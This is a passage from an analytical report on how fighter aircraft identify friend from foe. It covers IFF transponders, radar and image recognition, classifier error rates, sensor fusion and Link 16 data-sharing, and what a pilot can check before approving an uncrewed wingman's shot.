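Repeating the query helps if the first reply was lost by chance. If each query independently missed 5 per cent of friends, two queries would miss 0.25 per cent, and friends would make up about 2 per cent of the contacts that had not replied. But a broken transponder or a wrong key will fail the second time as well. The US Army Black Hawk helicopters that American fighters shot down over Iraq in 1994 had the wrong code set in one mode, so repeating the query in that mode would have returned the same wrong code.

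Pilots also switch IFF off on purpose. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so in Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace, and others had done it more recently near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean. They feared that any query, even a friendly one, would make the transponder transmit and reveal their position. Army Recognition quotes a former US Air Force member, now employed by Raytheon, which sells IFF equipment, who still describes limiting transmissions as a primary way to avoid being seen. According to the article, this also makes friendly forces harder to identify.

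The failure rate is therefore likely to be highest where misidentification is most dangerous. A rate measured on training flights at home would understate the rate for aircraft returning from a raid, like the damaged one in the matrix example.

If many of the silent friends are in standby, lethal interrogation could make a large difference. The second row of the table has 18 silent friends. If half of them have a Mode 5 transponder in standby and reply to it, nine friends and 10 enemies remain silent. The friendly share falls from 64 to 47 per cent, which is still far too high to treat silence as proof of an enemy.

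American doctrine has long allowed for such failures. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) called Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friends, but told commanders to prepare for it to malfunction. If it did, they might change the identification matrix or the rules of engagement, rely more on data links, redraw the zones where weapons could be used, or put more emphasis on safe-return procedures.

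### Identifying an engine or an airframe by radar

Non-cooperative target recognition can supply the evidence about enemies that IFF cannot. One method, jet engine modulation, uses an engine's spinning blades, which shift the frequency of part of the radar echo. If a compressor has 30 blades and turns 200 times a second, a blade passes any given point 6,000 times a second. This produces faint signals 6,000 hertz above and below the main echo from the airframe, and others at multiples of that spacing. The spacing changes with the throttle, so the computer has to separate the effect of engine speed from that of the number of blades before it can compare the result with a library of known engines.

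Bell and Grubbs (1993) wrote in *JEM modeling and measurement for radar target identification* that several experimental radars had already identified aircraft this way. They proposed a mathematical model of the echo that might shorten the time a radar must spend on each target.

The radar needs a view of the blades, usually through the engine's air intake. The fuselage hides them from the side, and a curved intake can hide them even from ahead. Range also limits detection of the blades, because an echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. If the blades account for one hundredth of the echo's power, a radar that can just detect an aircraft at 100 kilometres will get an equally strong signal from the blades at only about 32 kilometres. The radar can partly compensate by observing for longer.

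Even a perfect reading "identifies engines, not aircraft", according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Different types of aircraft can use the same engine model, and aircraft of the same type can use different ones. Some American F-16s have General Electric engines and others have Pratt & Whitney ones. The method should at least distinguish a fighter from an airliner, whose engines have larger and slower fans. But it may not distinguish an airliner from a military transport, since the Boeing 757 and the C-17, for example, use versions of the same engine.

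A second radar method measures the aircraft's structure. A simple pulse one microsecond long extends 300 metres through the air, and the echoes from two objects less than 150 metres apart in range overlap. A radar can obtain much finer detail by spreading its signal over a wide band of frequencies and compressing the echo in a computer. The resolution in range is

Δr = c / 2B,

where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. A bandwidth of 150 megahertz gives a resolution of one metre. The radar can then divide the echo from a fighter 15 metres long, seen from the front, into about 15 slices. The strength of the echo in each slice makes up a high-resolution range profile. *Radar HRRP Sequence Target Recognition Based on a Lightweight Spatiotemporal Fusion Network* describes such profiles as containing information about a target's shape, its dimensions and the places that reflect radar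 most strongly.

The profile depends on the aspect angle, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the radar's line of sight. At 60 degrees from the nose, the same fuselage covers only 7.5 metres in range, and reflections that were separate may merge. Front and side profiles differ so much that an air force needs a library covering every relevant aircraft at every angle. In one-degree steps all the way around and over 60 degrees of elevation, each type needs 21,600 profiles. Missiles or fuel tanks under the wings can change them again. At longer distances, noise may hide the weaker slices even when the aircraft is still easy to detect.

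An air force can rarely measure an enemy's fighter from every direction on a test range. *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition (NCTR)*, a Canadian defence research leaflet, proposes computing signatures from detailed digital models of the aircraft instead. *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition* (López-Rodríguez, Escot-Bocanegra and colleagues, 2014) tested this approach by comparing profiles measured from real aircraft with a library of simulated ones. This is a more realistic test than comparing simulations with each other, because a model can omit details that affect the real echo.

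### Identifying an aircraft by its emissions or image

An aircraft's own radio and radar signals can identify it without a radar echo. Each transmitter has characteristic frequencies and modulation, and a radar also has a characteristic pulse shape and repetition rate. These signals travel only one way, so their strength falls with the square of distance, while an echo's falls with the fourth power. An uncrewed wingman may therefore pick up a fighter's radar signal from farther away than the wingman's own radar could detect the fighter.

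The other aircraft has to transmit, however, and a fighter's radar sends most of its power forwards, so a receiver behind it may get little or nothing. A single receiver also measures direction much better than distance, which makes it harder to match the signal to the right radar track when several aircraft are in the same direction. Even a clear signal identifies only the transmitter, and manufacturers may sell the same radar to several countries or fit it to several types of aircraft.

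A computer can compare an image from an infrared sensor or optical camera with a library of known aircraft. *Image-based air target identification* (Glais and Ayoun, 1994) reported on a French defence ministry study that used this method to estimate an aircraft's type and attitude (the way it was pointing). A side view usually shows more of the outline than a front view, and cloud may prevent the sensor from getting any image.

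Distance reduces the detail a camera can capture. If each pixel covers 20 microradians, a fighter ten metres across spans about eight pixels at 65 kilometres and 50 at 10 kilometres. A national marking half a metre wide, which might settle whose aircraft it is, spans fewer than three pixels even at 10 kilometres. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) found that common methods for recognizing known targets and rejecting unknown ones worked reasonably well on images taken within 1,000 metres, but got worse at longer ranges as the targets appeared smaller. The experiments did not test a fighter's sensors against distant aircraft, so the range at which performance fell does not apply directly to air combat.

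### The same type in two air forces

Engine modulation, range profiles, emissions and images can help identify an aircraft's type, but none normally establishes its nationality at long range. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, and Greece and Turkey both fly the F-16. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and France both had Mirage F1s. After that war, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that Western and Soviet equipment had spread so widely that allies and enemies might well use the same aircraft.

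Suppose 10 of the 90 friendly aircraft in the earlier example are of the same type as the 10 enemies. A perfect recognition system would find 20 aircraft of that type, and half of them would be friendly. Better radar resolution would not change this, because the system already identifies every aircraft's type correctly.

The consequences of misidentifying an aircraft's type depend on which countries fly the types confused. In a US Army manual on identifying aircraft by eye, quoted in FAS's *Visual Aircraft Recognition*, one example is mistaking a hostile Su-24 for a friendly Tornado, which could let an enemy through. Mistaking one hostile type for another generally has no effect, unless a friendly country also flies one of them. A radar classifier that confused the same types would cause the same problem.

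### How often are automatic classifiers wrong?

Air forces do not normally publish the error rates of the recognition systems in their fighters. Most public evidence comes from academic classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to match range profiles to aircraft types. Their accuracy depends heavily on how closely the test data resemble the training data.

One widely used set of radar profiles covers only three aircraft: the Yak-42 airliner, the An-26 transport and the Cessna Citation business jet. They are about 36, 24 and 14 metres long, so a classifier could separate many of the profiles by length alone. *Variational Temporal Deep Generative Model for Radar HRRP Target Recognition*, published in 2020, used 7,800 of these profiles for training and 5,200 for testing. As in earlier studies, the training profiles covered almost all the aspect angles in the test, although the elevation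 angles differed. High accuracy on this task would be weak evidence that a classifier could distinguish two fighters of similar size from an unfamiliar angle.

*Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) tested a radar classifier on six simulated aircraft types, including the F-16, the F-22 and the Russian Tu-160 bomber. The classifier was 97.17 per cent accurate with jamming like that in its training data, but accuracy fell to 84.28 per cent when the jamming settings differed from those in training. On measured radar profiles of five civil types, it fell from 97.26 to 89.00 per cent. The result on real aircraft is encouraging, but the classifier only had to choose among types in its training data.

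A classifier can be 97 per cent accurate and still give many false warnings if most contacts are friendly, so an operator who knew only its accuracy would have far too much confidence in an enemy label. Suppose the 90 friends all fly one type of aircraft and the 10 enemies another, and that the simulated error rates apply equally to both. In familiar conditions, the classifier labels about 2.5 friends and 9.7 enemies as the enemy type, so 21 per cent of its enemy labels are wrong. With the unfamiliar interference, it labels about 14 friends and 8 enemies as the enemy type, so 63 per cent of those labels are wrong.

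Knowing the aspect angle can reduce these errors. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026), in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, tested classifiers on ships and ground vehicles. They point out that different targets can produce similar profiles from some directions. Giving the classifiers the aspect angle raised their accuracy by about 7 per cent on average. A radar does not measure this angle directly, so they estimated it from the target's movement, usually to within a few degrees, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The angle of a manoeuvring fighter would be harder to estimate, because its nose may not point in the direction it is travelling.

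Their work also shows how a test can overstate a classifier's accuracy. On one set of 100 ships, accuracy with a sequence of profiles rose from 65 to 97 per cent when one model received estimated angles. Brient and colleagues suspect that part of the gain arose because individual ships may have appeared more often at particular angles, which made the angle a clue to the ship's identity. On a second set with more even coverage, accuracy rose from about 80 to 90 per cent, which they consider a more reliable measure of the benefit.

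### Types absent from training

The simplest classifiers assign every target to one of the types they were trained on. *Radar Cross Section Based Statistical Recognition of UAVs at Microwave Frequencies* (2021) tested one that identifies small drones by the strength of their radar echoes. The classifier had not been trained on the DJI Mavic Pro, and it labelled all 100 samples of that drone as a different model, the Trimble zx5. The paper treats this as a sign that the system can find the most similar known drone. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a decision to fire, because a pilot could mistake 100 consistent wrong answers for strong confirmation.

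Designers can add a rule that rejects any target that does not resemble a known type closely enough, but the threshold is hard to choose. A strict threshold rejects many known aircraft whose signatures are noisy, while a loose one labels unknown aircraft as known types. According to the drone study, there is often no formula for the right value, and designers might have to try every possible unknown object to set it.

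Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, tested a newer classifier on 12 simulated aircraft types, three of which were left out of its training. It identified the known types with 96.29 per cent accuracy. Its AUROC for separating known from unknown types was 90.53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown aircraft is scored as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one.

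AUROC does not measure how many unknown aircraft the system would reject in use, because that depends on the threshold. If the scores for known and unknown aircraft formed two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 90.53 per cent, a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of known aircraft would catch about 58 per cent of unknown ones. The system would label the other 42 per cent as types in its library. Zhao and colleagues do not report this figure, and real scores may be distributed differently.

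Performance can be much worse with other sensors. *OSAD* (2024) tested the detection of aircraft in radar images from a Chinese satellite. Average precision, which rises as a system finds more of the aircraft and makes fewer false detections, was about 92 per cent for known types and 7.93 per cent for unknown ones. A satellite looking down at aircraft differs greatly from a fighter's radar looking across the sky, so these figures cannot predict how a fighter's system would perform. They do show that a system can score highly on known types and still nearly fail on unknown ones.

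Uncrewed wingmen are new types of aircraft, so an ally's recognition library may be too old to include them. One that predates the YFQ-42A, for example, contains no signature for it. If the wingman's transponder also fails, the ally's classifier might reject the aircraft as unknown or label it as the listed aircraft it most resembles, which could be an enemy one.

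## How do fusion and data links turn several reports into one identity?

A transponder reply or radar signature alone can seldom settle whose aircraft a distant contact is. Sensor fusion therefore draws on several sensors, including those of other units. The software matches each report to a track, updates the track's position, combines the evidence about identity, assigns a label and shares the result over a data link. A matching error carries through to the later steps, so a label can be wrong even when every sensor works properly.

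### Matching reports to tracks

In *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification*, Lemons, Carrington and colleagues (2018) of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, describe how the fighter combines several reports into one identity. Its fusion software takes in data from its radar, its infrared sensors, a receiver for other aircraft's radar signals, its communications and IFF equipment, and two data links. The software first determines whether each new item could update an existing track or might belong to a new object.

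A common test compares the distance between a report and a track's predicted position with the uncertainty in both. In one dimension, the formula is

d = |r − p| / √(σp² + σr²),

where p is the predicted position, r is the reported one, and σp and σr are the standard deviations of their errors. If these are 300 and 400 metres, their combined uncertainty is 500 metres. A report 1,000 metres from the prediction then has a d of 2. If the software accepts anything below 3, it will match this report to the track, but it will reject one that is two kilometres away.

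A limit of 3 keeps almost all the correct matches. It also accepts reports up to 1,500 metres to either side, a space that could easily contain two fighters in formation, or an airliner and its fighter escort. When a report fits two tracks, the software might choose the nearer one, find the set of pairings with the smallest total distance, or wait for more reports. Any of these methods can match the report to the wrong aircraft.

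Matching is harder when sensors measure different things. An infrared sensor gives a direction but no range, so any aircraft in that direction could be the source. Two aircraft can find the range from where their lines of sight cross, which the F-35 does automatically, according to Aviation Today (2018). But if two observers each see three aircraft at about the same height, their lines of sight can cross in nine places, and only three of those crossings are at real aircraft.

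### Updating the position

After the match, the software averages the predicted and reported positions, giving more weight to the more certain one. In the example, the prediction gets 64 per cent of the weight and the report 36 per cent. If the report was 1,000 metres north of the prediction, the new estimate is 360 metres north of the prediction. The standard deviation falls from 300 metres for the prediction to 240 metres for the new estimate, because the new estimate also uses the information in the report.

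This is a one-dimensional version of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking moving objects. A real tracker also estimates velocity and stores the uncertainties in a table called a covariance matrix. The F-35 keeps one of these matrices for each track as an estimate of the track's accuracy.

The improvement to 240 metres is real only if the report came from the right aircraft. If it came from another aircraft 1,000 metres to the north, the software has moved the track towards that aircraft and reduced the stated uncertainty. The second aircraft's next report will then match the track better than the last one did, with a d of about 1.4 instead of 2. A track can therefore drift from one aircraft to another without any single report looking wrong.

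### Combining the evidence about identity

Identity evidence can be combined with Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the contact is hostile than if it is not. In an invented example, one contact in ten is hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A recognition system reports "hostile" for 80 per cent of hostile aircraft and 8 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 10. One such report raises the odds to 10 to 9, a probability of 53 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises them to 100 to 9, or 92 per cent.

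Evidence against hostility has a likelihood ratio below 1. If the second report had instead been five times as probable for a harmless aircraft as for a hostile one, the odds that the aircraft was hostile would have fallen from 10:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18 per cent. The same rule applies to a missing IFF reply, which had a likelihood ratio of 20 in the earlier example where 31 per cent of silent contacts were friendly.

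The prior odds matter as much as the reports. If only one contact in 100 were hostile, the same two independent reports would give odds of 100 to 99 that the contact is hostile, a probability of about 50 per cent. Someone has to choose the prior, and a figure suited to the first night of a war would be badly wrong on a quiet patrol near an airline route.

The main alternative is Dempster-Shafer theory, which does not need a prior. Weight from a report can go to a group of identities, and some can stay uncommitted. A missing IFF reply might put 0.6 on "hostile or civil" and leave 0.4 uncommitted, while a signature might put 0.7 on "hostile" and leave 0.3. The theory's combination rule multiplies each pair of weights and assigns the product to the identities that both reports allow. The result is 0.7 on "hostile", 0.18 on "hostile or civil" and 0.12 uncommitted, which shows how much remains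 unknown.

When two reports contradict each other, the rule discards the contradictory products and scales up the rest. This can go badly wrong. If one sensor puts 0.99 on "hostile" and 0.01 on "civil", and another puts 0.99 on "friendly" and 0.01 on "civil", the rule gives "civil" a weight of 1, because it is the only identity with weight in both reports. The rule also assumes that the sources are independent. If the software combines the same 0.7 report with itself, the weight on "hostile" rises to 0.91 without any new evidence.

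### Assigning the label

A display needs a word or a symbol, so the software has to turn these numbers into a category. According to Lemons and colleagues, the F-35's software estimates each object's affiliation, class and type, and assigns a confidence to the estimate. It then checks the evidence and confidence against a rule based on the rules of engagement to decide whether the track qualifies for a declaration. The pilot can program this rule. The thresholds are not public.

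If the threshold for "hostile" were 90 per cent, the contact in the example would remain "unknown" after the first report and become "hostile" after the second. The label would not show how strong the evidence was. Contacts at 91 and 99.9 per cent would get the same symbol, although about one in 11 contacts at 91 per cent would be harmless, compared with only one in 1,000 at 99.9 per cent.

### What a Link 16 track message carries

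Units on Link 16 take turns to transmit. Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), which uses the older American name for Link 16, explains that each 12-second frame has 1,536 time slots for planners to divide among the units. Most of the messages have a fixed format. A report of an aircraft contains:

- its position, altitude, course and speed;
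- a track number of five characters, so that everyone can refer to the same object;
- a track quality from 0 to 15;
- its identification, which can include whether it is friendly, what kind of aircraft it is, what it is doing, its specific type and its nationality.

The guide's example of an identification is a friendly Canadian F/A-18 fighter on combat air patrol.

Track quality measures only the accuracy of a track's position, so a track can have the top value, 15, and the wrong identity. A value of 15 requires an accuracy better than 50 feet (about 15 metres), and zero marks a track that is not in real time. A pilot who took the number as a grade for the whole track would be too confident in its identity just when the missile was most likely to hit.

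Units also regularly report their own position and identity in PPLI messages, and may add their fuel, weapons and mission. The encryption makes these reports hard to fake, and the Application Center calls them one of the link's most important benefits because they can help prevent fratricide. The radios also measure when each message arrives, which gives the distance to the sender. A one-microsecond timing error would change that distance by 300 metres.

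However, a PPLI message protects a friendly aircraft only if the software matches it to the right track. If the aircraft's reported position is two kilometres off, a fighter's display might show a friendly symbol where there is no aircraft and an unidentified track where the friend is. If an enemy is flying close to the friend, the software might attach the friendly identity to the enemy. As with IFF, the lack of a message is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because airliners do not use Link 16, terminals break, and a crew can set its terminal to stop sending data.

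Most of the evidence behind a label stays with the unit that collected it. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) describes data links as passing on information "processed from" radar, IFF and other sources. An air track message gives the result of that processing, without the radar echo, the signature's second-best match or the reasons for the choice. Some evidence can travel separately, because Link 16 has other messages for the characteristics of radar signals and for managing IFF data. But a pilot who receives only the track cannot tell whether the label "hostile" came from two good signatures or from one controller's guess.

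The F-35 has a second link, the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL), that carries more information than Link 16. Lemons and colleagues say it shares each track's covariance, identification features and data from passive radio receivers, so the receiving aircraft can run its own fusion. According to Aviation Today, MADL is designed around a flight of four aircraft, and very few types other than the F-35 can use it. An F-35 therefore has to use Link 16 to share a track with most other aircraft.

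### Counting the same report twice

Data links make it easy to count one piece of evidence twice. For example, aircraft A gets a "hostile" result from its recognition system and shares the track. Aircraft B has the contact on radar but no identity evidence of its own, so its software copies A's label to B's track and sends that out. A third aircraft now has "hostile" reports from both A and B. If its software treats the two reports as independent, it will display a 92 per cent probability that the contact is hostile, although the evidence supports only 53 per cent.

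To prevent this, Link 16 has a rule that normally only the unit with the best data on a track reports it. The rule works only if the units recognize that they are tracking the same object, and it cannot remove evidence that a unit has already used to assign its own label. The table uses the same invented figures, with prior odds of 1 to 9.

| Evidence that has arrived | Correct probability of hostile | Probability if the software assumes independence |
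|---|---|---|
| A's report | 53% | 53% |
| A's report and an independent one from B | 92% | 92% |
| A's report and B's relay of it | 53% | 92% |
| A's report and two relays of it | 53% | 99% |
| A's report and one from B that uses the same signature library | 67% | 92% |

In the last row, B makes its own measurement but compares it with the same library A uses, so any gap in the library can mislead both. The row assumes that when A has reported "hostile", B does too for 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and 50 per cent of non-hostile aircraft. B's report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8.

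With a threshold of 90 per cent, B's relay is enough to change the contact's label from unknown to hostile. The commander who set that threshold presumably expected no more than one in ten hostile labels to be wrong, but nine in 19 of the labels produced this way, or 47 per cent, would be wrong.

The loop can also run in both directions. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two connected robots that take turns sending each other their estimates and combine them as if they were independent, which it calls circular reasoning. Each exchange lowers both robots' stated uncertainty, although neither has measured anything new. In general, the harm from ignoring such dependence ranges from negligible to disastrous. Relayed position data have the same effect. If the 400-metre report in the earlier example arrived twice, the track's stated uncertainty would shrink from 240 to 206 metres.

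### Provenance and conservative fusion

One remedy is to keep each identification's provenance, a record of which sensors and people it came from. B's message would then show that its label rested on A's signature reading at a certain time. The receiving computer would already have that reading and could ignore the copy. Every unit along the way has to preserve the record, and message formats need room for it. The record would also have to include which library each aircraft used, or the computer would miss the shared library in the table.

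The F-35 follows a simpler policy, according to Thomas Frey, Lockheed's chief scientist for information fusion, as quoted in Aviation Today. An F-35 shows its own pilot a picture that includes reports from other units, which Frey calls "rumors", but it sends the network only what its own sensors have measured. Another F-35 can then combine these first-hand reports without counting a rumour twice. The design is sound if it works as he describes, but it does not govern what other Link 16 users send. F-35s that carry the same data files may also still misidentify the same signal in the same way.

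*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) similarly recommends that, where possible, robots exchange innovations, the differences between each robot's new measurements and its predictions. Innovations are closer to independent than complete estimates, which contain everything the sender has already received.

If the connection between two estimates is unknown, designers can use conservative fusion. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, define this as a method that guarantees a limit on the error, so that the result never understates it. The best-known version is covariance intersection. For one direction, it calculates

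1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂²,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two estimates and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary fusion adds the two terms at full strength. Because the weights in covariance intersection add up to 1, combining an estimate with a copy of itself leaves its uncertainty unchanged.

Covariance intersection can still gain accuracy when the estimates have different strengths. If one radar locates an aircraft to within 100 metres east to west and 400 metres north to south, and another does the reverse, the method gives an uncertainty of 137 metres in both directions with equal weights. Ordinary fusion would give 97 metres, which is right only if the errors are independent.

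For identity, the equivalent is a weighted average of the log odds. If A and B both show 53 per cent, the result is 53 per cent. That is correct if B only relayed A's report, but if B made an independent identification, the answer should be 92 per cent. With two equally confident identifications, conservative fusion can remove all the benefit of the second, and a crew might wait too long to fire at a real enemy, although *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes the loss as modest. Provenance is more useful here because it can distinguish a relayed report from an independent one.

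The same textbook advises engineers to compare actual errors with those the software predicts, and to treat errors that are persistently larger as a sign that they have missed some connection. An air force can check identity this way on a test range, where the organizers have a list of every aircraft. It would be much harder in a war, because crews may never learn what a distant contact was.

### How tracks go wrong

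A merged track combines two aircraft, most likely because they are flying close together or because a sensor gives only a direction. The track then collects identity evidence from both. A friend's IFF reply may protect an enemy beside it, and an enemy's radar signal may get the friend chasing it labelled hostile. The pilot would see a single symbol and might not suspect that it represents two aircraft.

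The opposite error shows one aircraft as two. This can happen when the matching test is too strict or when the software does not allow for a small alignment error in one sensor. A duplicate makes the enemy force look larger. It can also separate an aircraft from its identity, because a friendly reply may attach to one copy and leave the other, a few hundred metres away, looking like an aircraft that did not reply.

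Tracks can also swap identities when aircraft fly close together. Most trackers predict that an aircraft will roughly continue on its course. If two fighters approach each other, then turn and go back the way they came, the software may record them as having flown past each other. The friend would then have the enemy's track number and label. If each label was 99 per cent reliable before, and there is an even chance that the labels were swapped, each aircraft now has a 50 per cent chance of being hostile. Carefully designed software would lower the confidence assigned to both labels, but simpler software would leave "friend" and "hostile" as they were. People can make a similar mistake if a system gives an old track number to a new aircraft, as happened aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988.

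Data can also become stale. Link 16 needs a clear line of sight or a relay, and a turning aircraft can lose both. At 300 metres per second, an aircraft flies 3.6 kilometres during one 12-second frame. The display may keep moving the symbol along the aircraft's last known course after the aircraft has turned. An identification made ten minutes ago is still valid only if the track has followed the same aircraft ever since.

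Finally, units may disagree about a label. One may have a valid friendly reply, while another has marked the same aircraft as hostile because of where it came from. Link 16 has messages for managing and correlating tracks and for reporting differences in IFF data, but someone must still decide which label to use. One rule would keep "friend" until a controller removed it. This would protect friendly pilots, but also an enemy who got the label through a merged track. Another rule would use the latest label, which would let one mistaken crew overwrite a correct identification. Under either rule, the pilot's display may show only the chosen label, with no sign that two crews disagreed.

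### What an F-35 pilot sees

In older fighters, the pilot did much of the fusion. Scott McLaren, a Lockheed test pilot who used to fly the F-16, recalls in Defense.info's *Scott “Shark” McLaren on F-35 Sensor Fusion* that the radar was on one screen, targeting data on another and the Link 16 picture perhaps on a third. He had to combine them in his head. This took attention he could have used for tactics, but he could have seen a disagreement between the radar and the link.

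The F-35 pilot gets one picture, on a touchscreen 20 inches (51 centimetres) wide and on the helmet's visor. About once a second, the software ranks the tracks and checks whether each one's position and identity are good enough. If something is missing, it can direct a sensor to look for it. Lemons and colleagues describe these as features of the finished design, and there is little reason to doubt that they exist, but the manufacturer's engineers are not neutral judges of how well they work.

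Frey gave an example with 35 aircraft around an F-35. The infrared sensor might detect all of them, but only as directions. The electronic warfare receivers might pick up 22, and the radar might have six in view. The F-35's own sensors would then give only a direction for between seven and 13 of the aircraft. Frey said that with data from allies added, the system could show the position of all 35 and which were foes. The range and identity of the aircraft known only by direction would depend heavily on other units' reports, but the pilot might see the same kind of symbol for them as for an aircraft that the F-35 had identified itself.

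According to Aviation Today, the system gives each determination a confidence percentage, and pilots can ask for information about particular targets. The article does not say whether the display shows the percentage or whether pilots can find out which sensors and units produced a label. Lemons and colleagues do not describe a way to look up a label's sources either. Much about the F-35's cockpit is secret, so it may still offer one.

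Independent testers found serious problems during development. Defense Update's *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (2017) quotes Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, as reporting that tracks split by mistake and single targets appeared as several. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, describes one form of the error in *F-35 Continues to Stumble*: the radar and the infrared targeting system detected the same aircraft, and the display showed two. Pilots learned to switch off some sensors to remove the extra tracks. Gilmore called this workaround "unacceptable for combat" because it defeated the purpose of combining sensors. Lemons and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that the last few software versions of the development phase aimed to reduce such clutter, but they give no error rate from before or after.

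Fusion also depends on data that engineers load before the flight. The F-35 identifies radars by comparing their signals with a mission data file. *F-35 JSF*, the aircraft's chapter in the Pentagon test office's fiscal 2016 report, said these files were essential but that the laboratory was not expected to have the equipment to test and optimize them fully against modern threats until 2020. A gap in the file could affect every F-35 carrying it, and the pilots might take their matching labels as confirmation.

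DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the test office's latest assessment, covers fiscal year 2025 and does not mention false tracks. It reports that the aircraft's mission software can become unstable and that pilots may have to reset it in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The office had not yet seen a dedicated operational test of F-35s with the newest computers. There is therefore no recent public measurement of how often F-35 fusion produces a wrong or duplicate track.

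Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that an artificial intelligence model had produced an "independent Combat ID" on an F-35 pilot's display during a test flight in Nevada. The model resolved ambiguities among radio and radar emitters, and engineers retrained it within minutes to recognize a new class of emitter before the next flight. The pilot still reviews the result and remains responsible for the final decision, according to The Jerusalem Post. Lockheed published no accuracy figures and did not explain in what sense the identification is independent. If the model and the jet's existing software analyse the same signals, they may agree for that reason, and a pilot who treated them as two sources would count much of the evidence twice.

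An uncrewed wingman would add still more sources. *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion*, by Mitchell and Schuck (2024), who also work for Lockheed, says that engineers must tune every practical fusion system for a particular application, usually for a specific set of sensors and types of track. Software tuned for a fighter's own radar may therefore give the wrong weight to reports from a wingman with a different radar. The data format can also cause trouble. Greg Lemons told Aviation Today that the Link 16 standard leaves so much leeway that information that seems good to the sender can simply confuse the other aircraft's software. To check for this, Lockheed flew a receiver that showed what other aircraft would get from the F-35.

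## What can the pilot check before approving the wingman's shot?

A pilot can check a "hostile" label only against evidence from a different source. How much of that evidence exists depends on whether the fighter's own sensors are tracking the target, only the uncrewed wingman's sensors are, or both aircraft have only a track received over the network.

### The fighter's own sensors hold the target

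If the fighter's radar is tracking the target and the wingman is in a better position to shoot, the pilot can query the target with the fighter's IFF interrogator, point the infrared sensor at it, look for a radar signature, and compare the target's height and speed with an airliner's. A crew has the same evidence when it finds a target itself and fires its own missile. AviationNews.eu reported that for the F-15EX fighter's first missile shot, the crew detected a target drone with onboard sensors, obtained a track accurate enough for a weapon, and fired an AIM-120.

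The pilot identifies a contact on the fighter's radar, but the wingman attacks a contact in its own computer, and the two may be different aircraft. Suppose an enemy is flying 1.5 kilometres west of a friendly aircraft, and an alignment error makes the wingman's radar show both of them one kilometre too far west. The friend then appears half a kilometre from the position the fighter sent for the enemy, and the enemy appears one kilometre from it. Software that chose the contact nearest that position would attack the friend, even though the pilot had identified the enemy correctly.

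If the wingman reported the position of its chosen contact, the pilot might still miss the error, because the same misalignment would put that position closer to the enemy on the fighter's display. A picture of both contacts with the chosen one marked would work better, because the pilot could see that the wingman had picked the eastern aircraft. The public accounts of the four missile shots describe no such check.

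### Only the wingman's sensors hold it

Air forces want uncrewed wingmen partly for their sensors. According to Trevithick, the American ones will extend the sensor reach of the fighters they accompany. If a wingman flies 40 kilometres ahead and detects an aircraft 65 kilometres beyond that, the target is 105 kilometres from the pilot. That may be beyond the range of the fighter's radar, or the pilot may have switched the radar off to avoid detection.

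The pilot then has the wingman's track and label, and anything else the link can carry. A picture would help, but even a small one takes time to send. On a hypothetical link that gives the wingman 10,000 bits a second, an 80,000-bit image would take eight seconds.

The pilot can use the fighter's IFF interrogator as a check that does not depend on the wingman's sensors, by aiming a query toward the wingman's track. A transponder's reply travels only one way, whereas a radar pulse must travel out and back, so the fighter may get a reply from an aircraft that its radar cannot detect. A valid reply would be a good reason to withhold approval, but silence would prove no more than it does at shorter range. The fighter must also transmit to send the query, which may reveal its position.

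The value of the wingman's own evidence depends on its sensors, and the US Air Force has not published which ones its production aircraft will carry. TWZ's *Our First Look At The YFQ-44A ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2025) reported what looked like a camera on top of the nose and suggested that an infrared search sensor could fit in the same place. Anduril told TWZ it could not give further details. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force begins AIM-120 beyond visual range missile integration* describes a bay in the front of the YFQ-44A that can take a radar, an infrared sensor or electronic warfare equipment, but does not show which, if any, the Air Force will install. In November 2026, Rogoway wrote that much about both American designs was still unknown.

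Test aircraft offer some hints about the sensors a wingman might carry. Raytheon has a contract to put its compact PhantomStrike radar on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test autonomy software, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA to Receive Raytheon’s PhantomStrike Radar* (2025). In another test, General Atomics' MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet that stands in for the new wingmen, measured the distance to other aircraft and tracked them without radar, as Unmanned Systems Technology (2026) reported. General Atomics itself claims that its aircraft can also classify targets this way.

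Finding the range without radar can introduce an error that the pilot would not see, because a wrong position could look as definite on the fighter's display as one measured by radar. A passive sensor measures only direction, so a single aircraft has to estimate range by moving sideways and measuring how the direction changes. Leaving aside the target's approach, the direction to an aircraft 65 kilometres away changes by about 4.4 degrees when the wingman moves five kilometres across the line of sight. If the target also moves one kilometre the same way, the change is only 3.5 degrees, and software that ignored this movement would place the target 81 kilometres away. Further turns by the wingman would let better software separate the two movements, but they take time.

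### The target is known only from a network track

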